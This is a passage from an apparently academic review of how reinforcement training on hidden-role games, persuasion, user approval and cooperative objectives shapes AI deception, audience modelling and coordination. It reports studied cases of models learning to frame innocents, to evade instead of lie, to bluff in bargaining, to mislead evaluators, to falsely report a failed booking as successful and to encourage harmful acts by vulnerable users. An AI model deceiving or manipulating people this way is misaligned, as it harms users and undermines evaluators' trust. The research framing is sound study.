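Self-play was the worst of the three forms of training that He and colleagues tried, although it should have been the best if, as the Machiavellian hypothesis holds, social intelligence comes from facing rivals that keep improving. When one model controlled both teams, it improved as fast as the others at first and won 69% of the trained games after 40 rounds. Around round 90 it collapsed and began to produce text until it hit the length limit, and the same thing happened when the researchers restarted it. On the trained games, training a whole team against Gemma-3-27B worked as well as training a single seat, but it produced fewer wins on new games (about 47%).

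The collapse was probably a technical failure, so it is weak evidence about whether arms races create social skill. Self-play has worked in simpler games. *SPIRAL* (2025) used it to train language models without human supervision on zero-sum games, including Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker for two players. It aimed to improve reasoning, and He and colleagues cite it as evidence that self-play can do so. The improvement was not clearly social, because a two-player poker game has no teammates to coordinate with, and a player can get far by calculating odds. *SPIRAL* thus supports the idea that rivals give a model new things to learn, but it doesn't show that the model learns about other minds.

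In He and colleagues' experiment, the best results came from practice against a fixed opponent stronger than the learner, so the gains they found did not require an escalating contest. But practicing against a single opponent had a drawback when the model had to deceive someone else.

### What the hidden players learned

The researchers tested the trained model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against. The table shows the trained model's win rate on each side, over all six games.

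| Side and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against the training opponent | 44 | 61 |
| Majority, against the new opponent | 41 | 57 |
| Hidden, against the training opponent | 52 | 74 |
| Hidden, against the new opponent | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The model's skill at catching liars, learned through reinforcement, carried over almost completely to the new opponent, but its learned skill at lying did not carry over at all. This is probably because most liars leave similar evidence in their votes and claims, whereas a successful lie exploits a particular listener's weaknesses. The earlier imitation stage had raised hidden-side wins against the new opponent from 27% to 37.5%, so deceptive play can transfer if the model learns it from varied examples. Reinforcement against one unchanging opponent apparently taught the model what that opponent would believe.

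It also changed how the hidden players deceived. They accused someone they knew to be innocent in 22% of their speeches after imitation, 34% at round 180 and 40% at round 240. Over the same period, statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%, leaving out Undercover, where a hidden player naturally copies the others' descriptions. Other players can check a false claim about a vote against the record of the game, but they cannot easily disprove "I find Robert suspicious". In McNally and Jackson's terms, the model shifted to lies with a high q, the chance that a deception goes unrecognised.

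Framing a villager is part of playing a werewolf, so these figures are weak evidence about the model's disposition. He and colleagues therefore tested the model on 290 dialogues from AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. A language model played the human and judged whether each answer was truthful, a partial lie (concealing or equivocating) or an outright falsehood.

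| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| After imitation | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| Reinforcement, round 180 | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| Reinforcement, round 240 | 24% | 45% | 31% |

The change in style did carry over outside the game. Reinforcement made the model less likely to state a falsehood and more likely to evade the question, while the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. Someone who counted only false statements would conclude that the game had made the model more honest, even though customers asking about a product would be no better informed.

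The experiment does not prove that playing the hidden side caused this shift, because it lacked a comparison model given the same amount of reinforcement on a game without deception. Language models may also become evasive for other reasons. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, another hidden-role game, with a Llama 3.2 model that they had not trained on the game. About 91% of its deceptive remarks were vague or noncommittal and only 2% were false, although the vagueness did not help it win. They suggest that ordinary safety training penalises plain falsehoods but not evasion. If so, reinforcement on games moved Qwen3-4B towards a habit that other training can also produce.

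### Rewarding social reading and influence directly

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about learning from wins and losses. The researchers trained one player in each of six hidden-role games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The other players were language models that did not learn. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where a team must work out who is sabotaging its missions, the reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole of training. Zhang and colleagues found the clearest success in Secret Hitler, where the reward ended at 0.63, but it averaged 0.61 over the whole of training, so the model may not have improved much there either.

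Their explanation is that it is too hard to tell from a win what caused it. A player can reason well and lose because a teammate votes foolishly, or reason badly and win by luck. An experiment with fixed roles in the game Avalon supports this. In Avalon, the evil team can lose its missions and still win if one of its members, the Assassin, identifies Merlin, a player on the good team who has secret knowledge. The Assassin's success therefore depends heavily on one social judgment, and of the four roles tested, only the Assassin showed clear and lasting improvement from win-loss training. The trained Assassin said very little during discussions, often just agreeing, and concentrated on the final guess.

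The researchers then rewarded social reading directly. The model read part of a game and had to say who was on which side. For a set of suspects, the reward was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the suspects who are guilty) and recall R (the share of the guilty who are among the suspects):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If there are two werewolves and the model names both plus one innocent player, precision (P) is 2/3, recall (R) is 1 and the reward is 0.8. Unlike a win, this reward comes right after the inference and does not depend on other players' mistakes.

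Every model family that completed this training got better at reading other players. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. It also made better use of accumulating evidence. Its score for identifying werewolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of the game, but from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. Better answer formatting alone would not explain the larger gain on the third day.

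These scores come from the training runs, so they do not show whether the skill would carry over to a different kind of task. He and colleagues cite a warning from Sarangi and Salam, who rewarded small models for solving theory of mind problems. Those models improved on similar problems but not on problems with a different structure.

Social influence was harder to train, because even a good argument gets no reward if the listeners ignore it. In one task, the model played a helper of the werewolf in One Night Werewolf. It chose an innocent target and was rewarded when the other players voted for that target instead of the werewolf. The rate of successful votes rose by between 2% and 29%, depending on the model. A more structured task in Avalon gave steadier results, with all five models improving by 11% to 21%. The other players voted on a proposed team, heard one message from the trained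 model and voted again, so the researchers could measure the message's effect. Such rewards reinforce messages that sway listeners, whether or not the messages are true, and training on an audience's approval can do the same.

Influencing other players also depends on reading them correctly, because a persuasive player who suspects the wrong person misleads the whole village. Without training the models further, Zhang and colleagues asked those on the good side in Werewolf to plan how to sway the others, to track who might be a werewolf, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 12% when asked only to plan its influence, and 34% when asked to do both.

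Finally, the researchers trained all the players on one side together, with rewards for reading, influence and useful events during the game. The win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to around 70% in Avalon. Zhang and colleagues stress that the reward did not include winning, but it did include voting out an opponent. Villagers win Werewolf by voting out the werewolves, so the training came close to rewarding a win in stages. The trained villagers also won 72% to 96% of games against nine different models playing the werewolves. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the majority's skills carry over to new opponents. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test for trained werewolves.

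### Why the two studies disagree about winning

Zhang and colleagues conclude that wins and losses are not enough to train social play, while He and colleagues conclude that they are. Model size does not explain the disagreement, since both groups used versions of Qwen3-4B, among other models.

The most important difference may be the starting point. The model trained by He and colleagues had already imitated winning players, which raised its win rate on the trained games from 33% to 57% before reinforcement began. It could already make legal moves and sensible accusations, so reinforcement could select among reasonable games. Zhang and colleagues describe no such preparation. A model that rarely plays well gives the algorithm few good games to learn from, and rewarding those few may reinforce whatever else happened in them instead of the good play.

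The studies also measured success differently. He and colleagues trained the model in a single seat but tested it in every seat on its team, using a fixed set of deals. Small improvements can add up when all the teammates have them, and conventions such as repeating the Seer work only if everyone follows them. Zhang and colleagues tracked one trained player among untrained ones, in roles that kept changing, so the results were noisy and a real improvement could be hard to see. But changing roles cannot be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues' model improved on both sides of the game.

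Nobody has tested these explanations by adding the imitation stage to Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If they are right, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because rewarding a model for winning can improve its social play once it has some competence, while more specific rewards help when it has to learn a skill that winning barely depends on.

### Haggling with a fixed seller

In bargaining, the outcome itself is more informative, because a buyer can do slightly better or worse instead of only winning or losing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer had a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

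R = (B − P) / |B − C|

It got nothing without a deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The game is mixed-motive when B is above C.

The buyer's behaviour went through four phases. It first learned to open with very low offers. In the second phase, its offers became so low that sellers refused them, and fewer deals went through. It then moderated its offers, and more sellers agreed. Finally, it lowered its opening offers again but kept talking for longer, and about 90% of the possible deals went through. The second phase resembles the deadlock between stubborn agents in the Groningen simulations, although here only the buyer was learning.

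After training, the buyer captured 84% of the available gain in the deals it made, up from 24%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model in general, captured 44%. Against a seller it had not faced in training, played by GPT-5.4, the trained buyer's share fell to 41%, but the next best buyer got only 18%. Training against one fixed opponent can therefore teach tactics that also work against another.

A published transcript shows that the buyer had learned to bluff. It had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that was listed at $70 and had cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it offered $50, then told the seller that $56 was its maximum and paid that, for a reward of zero. After training, it opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". It later offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher," although it could have paid $26 more. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 26/32.76,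 or about 0.79.

The transcript of the final phase is less impressive than Liu and colleagues' name for it, "advanced persuasion", suggests. The buyer's instructions included an example in which a shopper pleads a tight budget and offers $10, and the seller said early on that it could not go below $30, which is what the buyer ended up paying. The buyer had learned to start low, wait and bluff, and this worked on a seller that gave away its position. The researchers did not measure how often the buyer bluffed or whether it became less honest in other conversations. They also did not test whether it had become better at inferring a seller's cost, which would have been a sign of social reading.

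### The comparison that nobody has made

Hidden-role games fit all three evolutionary positions, so they can't show which is right. Villagers compete against werewolves and coordinate with each other. A Machiavellian can attribute the villagers' better voting to the rivalry, while a Vygotskian can attribute it to their shared reward. The third view, that cooperation and deceit drive each other, predicts the most learning when the two are mixed, as they are here. To test that prediction, researchers would also have to train the model on purely competitive and purely cooperative games.

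The narrow Machiavellian position predicts large gains in misleading others, but the model trained by He and colleagues became better at misleading only the opponent it had trained against. Its gains in catching liars and acting together transferred more widely. A Machiavellian could fairly reply that the opponent never learned, so there was no arms race to make the model's deception more sophisticated.

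All the models trained on these games in 2026 were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they played only against other language models. The best current models are far more capable. They may start with better social skills and so have less to learn from such games, or they may find deceptions that a small model would not try. People may be harder or easier to fool than Gemma-3-27B.

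No published study appears to have trained two copies of one model on the same game, with a competitive reward for one copy and a cooperative reward for the other, though some come close. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) compared cooperative and competitive versions of a task, but used them to test models that interpret images and text, not to train them. Most of the models behaved much the same in both versions. Several showed more facial expression when cooperating, but their signals were no more informative. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used self-play in both cooperative and competitive games, but these were different games, which pose different problems whatever the reward.

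An experiment by Hua and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, may come closest to isolating the effect of rivalry. Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B in each of six two-party settings, including haggling over a price and scheduling a meeting. Training in one setting helped most in others where the interaction had a similar structure. Haggling and scheduling differ in how far the two sides' interests conflict, but they also differ in topic and in what counts as a good result, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rivalry from these other differences.

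## What persuasion and approval rewards teach AI systems

When developers train a system to persuade or please people, the reward depends on whether a listener buys a product, changes their mind or clicks a thumbs-up, whereas in Werewolf the rules decide who has won. If outwitting others requires understanding them, rewarding influence should make a system both more deceptive and better at modelling its audience. Experiments partly support the prediction about deception but give much less support to the one about modelling.

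### Learning to please

An early warning came from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small assistant model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The condition for deceiving a fallible judge predicts the most deceit when, as here, the task is impossible and the user cannot check the answer.

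In another setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do things such as take drugs or steal, because they gave it good ratings for doing so. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward such encouragement, and gave those users background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the models before training. Extra safety training, or a second language model that filtered out bad conversations, helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the researchers designed the users' reactions, the experiment shows what training does when such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

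*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect on human evaluators. Models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. In a further experiment, models were rewarded only for answering questions correctly or writing programs that passed every test. They became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Rewarding correctness reduced the incentive to mislead but did not teach the models to explain their answers well.

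The models in both studies are now old. Later experiments have used rewards closer to those of a market or an election campaign, and have tested persuasion on thousands of real people.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models a real product description, candidate biography or news article as the source for each message and instructed them to stay faithful to it. A model wrote two messages from the same source. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character gave their thoughts on the two messages and picked one.

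In the first training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The second method also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts, by minimising

L = −log P(winning message) − Σ log P(thoughts of audience member i)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and the sum runs over all 20 audience members. The second term is large when the model predicts the thoughts badly, so training pushes the model to anticipate them.

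El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles in each task. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: reward only | Qwen: reward and thoughts | Llama: untrained | Llama: reward only | Llama: reward and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
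| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Unsupported figures in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Both training methods increased nine of the ten rates, but the increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. When Qwen trained on the reward alone, its rate of misrepresentation rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches in 1,024. The largest increase was 189%, in the rate of unsupported figures in Qwen's posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. The rate of unsupported figures in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

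El and Zou call the unsupported figures disinformation, but their check only tested whether a message contained numbers that were not in its source. It caught real errors, such as a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. It would also have flagged a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

In sales, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose more than Llama's, but its success with customers rose less. After training on the reward alone, Qwen won 50.08% of its contests with its untrained version, no better than chance. Llama won 56.26%, although its rate of misrepresentation had hardly changed, so most of its improvement must have come from something other than deception the check could detect. Real people also preferred a trained Llama model's pitches, in 520 of 925 choices. El and Zou report no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of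 the harm may come from the additional training rather than from the audience's preferences.

If learning to model an audience made a persuader more deceptive, adding the audience's thoughts to the training should have made the problems worse. Adding them worsened six of the ten measures, improved three and left one unchanged. Averaged over all ten, training on the reward alone raised the problem rates by 0.95 percentage points, and adding the thoughts raised them by only another 0.07.

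That conclusion is less certain for a second audience, which El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With this audience, adding the thoughts worsened seven of the ten measures, and 4.8% of Qwen's posts contained unsupported figures, compared with 2.4% after training on the reward alone. But the thoughts also gave the models many more examples of GPT-4o-mini's writing, and El and Zou acknowledge that an audience played by GPT-4o-mini may favor its own style.

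### More claims, and more false ones

Political persuasion offers better evidence, because researchers have measured its effect on real people and checked the models' claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation.

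The researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. In the first, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, a separate reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, without changing the persuader itself.

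Imitation had no clear effect on persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Selecting replies for influence made the models 2.32 points more persuasive, lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, and led the models to make about one more factual claim per conversation.

The additional falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, persuasion depended on the number of claims, and false claims had no detectable extra effect after controlling for the total. Accuracy probably falls because a model that makes more claims runs out of well-supported ones. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to argue with facts, and 62% of them were accurate.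 With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

The same mechanism helps explain why AI now persuades better than experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with five groups of people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The figures are percentage points on a 0–100 agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused | AI's lead over them |
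|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. AI also raised more than professional fundraisers when people could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

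The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and the debaters about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters, so its earlier advantage apparently came from the quantity of its arguments. The researchers gave these models instructions and did not train them to persuade, so the experiments cannot show what such training would teach, but they do show that a reward for persuasion would be likely to reinforce making many arguments.

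### Persuading without finding out what people think

A speaker can make many claims while knowing little about the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to test how much knowledge of the listener persuasion requires.

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. The persuader wants proposal A, while the target at first prefers C and lacks four facts about the proposals. The target will switch to A if it learns the right two facts, but will choose B if it learns all four. The persuader therefore has to work out what the target knows and wants, then share only the two facts that lead to A. It can see the target's knowledge and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask about them or infer them in the "hidden" condition.

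In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had heard. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. A persuader who picked one of the nine facts at random n times would succeed with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The success rate peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6. In the second experiment, people replaced the program and played characters with assigned values. In the third, people decided according to their own values.

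| Target | Persuader | Success when hidden | Success when revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance unless it could see the target's knowledge and values. When these were hidden, it revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders revealed 2.5 and asked more questions. Yet in the same condition, o3 persuaded about half of the people with assigned values while asking them an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Its messages in those games would have convinced the program 2% of the time.

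The people's choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been, so they were not being foolish. They often volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals seemed equally good, they may have chosen the one the persuader preferred. In the third experiment, a persuader could also change what people valued.

These results weaken the assumption that influence requires mentalizing. If a system can persuade ordinary listeners without finding out what they think, rewarding persuasion does little to teach it to find out. The human persuaders also asked few questions once their targets were human, so skill at influencing others is poor evidence of mentalizing in people too. Similarly, a baboon's successful trick does not show that it understands its victim.

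The paper's title may go too far, however. When o3 could see the target's beliefs and values, it was very good at choosing what to say, which is a use of theory of mind, but it failed to find out those beliefs and values for itself. Moore and colleagues accept that weak multi-step planning or an unusually unhelpful partner could also explain this failure. In the experiments with people, they had to discard more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values it was supposed to have. The 94% success rate comes from only 18 games.

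*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with the same program, in which the older model o1-preview showed the same weakness. It succeeded in 78% of the revealed games but did not clearly beat chance in the hidden ones. Current models are much more capable than either model, and may ask better questions.

### When a model of the audience helps

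A reward for persuasion might still teach a system about its audience if that knowledge paid well enough. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to change the opinions of another language model. The audience rated its agreement with a claim and with the opposite claim, each from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score:

S = 0.5 + (rating of claim − rating of opposite) / 8

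When the score rose, the main reward was the share of the remaining distance that the persuader had covered:

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

Moving the audience from 0.25 to 0.50 earned 0.33, and moving it from 0.50 to 0.75 earned 0.50.

Some persuaders trained on this reward alone, while others also had a model of the audience. Before each turn, the second group listed likely objections to their claim, and a separate classifier estimated how strongly the audience agreed with each. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, over three collections of topics.

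| Persuader | Audience | Untrained | Reward only | Reward and audience model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B (new) | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4 (new) | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B (new) | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
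| Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4 (new) | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The audience model helped in five of the six comparisons, which suggests that the reward alone had not taught the persuaders to anticipate their audience. Persuaders trained only on the reward tended to repeat their arguments from one turn to the next. The Qwen persuader became worse at convincing Phi-4 than it had been before training. As with lying in hidden-role games, it had learned some tactics that worked mainly on its training partner.

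Knowing the listener seems to help less in political conversations with people. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, while telling the models to argue with facts increased it by more than two points.

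The therapy chatbot, in contrast, learned to tell its users apart, perhaps because the best reply varied more from one user to another. Exploitable users rated it well for encouraging a harmful plan, while other users rated it badly, so it could get better ratings by distinguishing them. In a political argument, the same facts persuade many different people. A reward for influence probably teaches a system to read its audience mainly when no single message works on everyone. Even the chatbot's skill may have been shallow, because the users' background details were strong clues to who was exploitable.

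### Can persuasion inform?

Defenders of persuasive AI can reply that changing people's minds often helps them. A doctor who persuades a patient to take a useful medicine has not manipulated anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that about 81% of the claims they checked were accurate, and the 2026 study suggests that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed if it replaces less accurate campaigning.

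*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) develops this idea using the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion. In this theory, a sender decides in advance what information to reveal and can gain a good deal without lying, even though the receiver is rational, knows the sender's policy and updates their beliefs correctly.

Suppose that 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, and that a buyer will take a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no information, the buyer never buys. If the dealer reveals everything, the buyer takes the 30% that are good. But the dealer could announce an inspection that passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. The share of cars that pass is then

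0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the cars that pass inspection are good, so the buyer takes them all, and the dealer sells twice as many cars as with full disclosure. The buyer knows exactly how the inspection works. But if the buyer gains as much from a good car as they lose on a bad one, the inspection gives them no benefit on average. Persuasion can therefore be truthful and informative without benefiting the person being persuaded.

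Cheng and You trained a Llama model with three billion parameters to change the opinions of a larger one. Over three rounds of conversation, its average effect on a seven-point scale rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and from 1.34 to 1.67 with a Mistral model not used in training. Cheng and You report that the trained model gave more information and expressed more appropriate degrees of confidence, but they support this with examples rather than counts. The reward depended only on the receiver's final opinion, so a false statement would have been rewarded just as much as a true one if it had the same effect.

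Listeners do not seem to correct for this. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' impression that the persuader had made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A reward based only on their reactions therefore does almost nothing to make a system accurate.

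A developer could add that pressure by reducing the reward for each false claim. This looks feasible, since the automatic fact-checker in the 2025 study agreed well with professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But the penalty would not stop a system from selecting true facts that favour its side, as the dealer's inspection does.

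## What cooperative objectives teach AI systems

A reward for persuasion counts only the speaker's success. A developer who wants a system to get along with others might instead reward it for results it shares with them. Suppose two warehouse robots both earn a reward whenever either delivers a parcel. This could have three different effects. The robots may become skilled at coordinating, for instance by staying out of each other's way. They may become willing to help each other even when the helper loses by it. They may also become willing to help outsiders, such as a visitor whose trolley is stuck in the aisle.

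Agents trained on a shared reward practice only coordination, because anything their partner gains is also their own gain. As with the simulated stag hunters described earlier, a tester can tell a generous agent from a selfish one only if the helper has to give something up to help.

### Private conventions

Even skill at coordinating may be useless with a new partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine by chance and score 1 every time. If one of them then plays with an agent from a separately trained pair, which settled on its lever in the same way, they have a 1 in 9 chance of matching,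 for an average score of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers could single out, but agents that train together have no reason to choose it, because it is worth less.

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, shuffles the interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training. It maximises the average, over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, of

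J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and J is their expected score. An agent that always pulls the third lever now finds its partner pulling any of the nine. Agents trained this way settled on the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 with strangers too. The designer has to know in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable, which is easy with levers and hard in most real tasks.

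Similar conventions appear in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must use hints about colour or number to play cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. This is efficient between agents that trained together, but an unfamiliar partner would think the hint was about blue cards.

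By late 2026, strong language models had made coordination with strangers much easier. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a language model was told to write a game-playing program that would work with partners others had developed independently. It tested the program by pairing it with a copy, and revised it for up to two hours. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, where the maximum is 25. Off-belief learning is an older method that discourages agents from reading private codes into earlier moves.

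| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an agent from a separate run | With a bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| The same, with a description of the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Self-play that also imitates a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 22.0 |

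Off-belief learning enables agents from separate training runs to cooperate with each other, but it does not teach them human conventions, so they may still fail to cooperate with anyone else. The best results came from combining self-play with a program written by someone who had read those conventions.

The improvement was larger in Overcooked V2, where two agents cook together in a simulated kitchen. In one kitchen where partners have to agree on a convention during the game, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from separate runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 161 and 155. The programs signalled which convention they would use, detected when a partner departed from it and switched if necessary. Six months earlier, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) had described this kind of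 task as difficult even for strong methods.

Nobody trained these language models to cooperate for the experiment, so their success probably reflects general ability. Familiarity with the games does not seem to explain it, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. But the models learned from much of the same human writing, which may help their programs agree.

Chirra and colleagues also asked the models to maximise the score with a copy instead of with strangers, changing only the objective and the way of choosing the final program. The more capable models scored higher with copies, but their scores dropped more when they were paired with strangers. When the objective was to work with strangers, the more capable models were better at that. More capable models were therefore better at whichever kind of coordination the objective called for, including coordination through private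 conventions.

All of these partners were programs, but *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) studied how people coordinate with each other in Hanabi. For each card played, the researchers calculated the chance of failure for a player who used only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. For example, if eight equally likely possibilities remain and three of them are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than calculated, so their partners' choice of hints must have conveyed more than the hints' literal content. The infants described earlier faced a similar problem when they interpreted pointing differently depending on the game they were playing.

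People also benefited when an AI partner chose its hints by reasoning about which actions they should prompt. With one such partner, 14.4% of people's plays failed, compared with 34.4% with a partner that did not reason this way, although the plays were similarly risky judging by the hints' literal content. This does not prove that people thought about their partner's intentions, because a partner that just tended to point out playable cards would also make plays safer than the literal content suggests.

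Developers can also make coordination less dependent on one partner by varying the partners in training. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) first train many agents in self-play and group them by how well they score together. They then train other agents to adapt to some, but not all, of these groups. The final agent practises with both inflexible and partly flexible partners, so it has to find out whether a partner can switch to a better convention or whether it should adapt to the partner instead. When paired with partners that could follow several conventions, it did better than agents trained with earlier methods.

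A reward for finishing the task may not be enough even with a single partner. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) found that, in a simulated encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle, agents rewarded only for finishing the task performed worse than agents with additional rewards, including one for being predictable.

### Shared scores and private goals

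Several groups have trained language models on cooperative games or on conversations between characters. Most of the rewards were not shared, so the results are weaker evidence about helpfulness than they seem.

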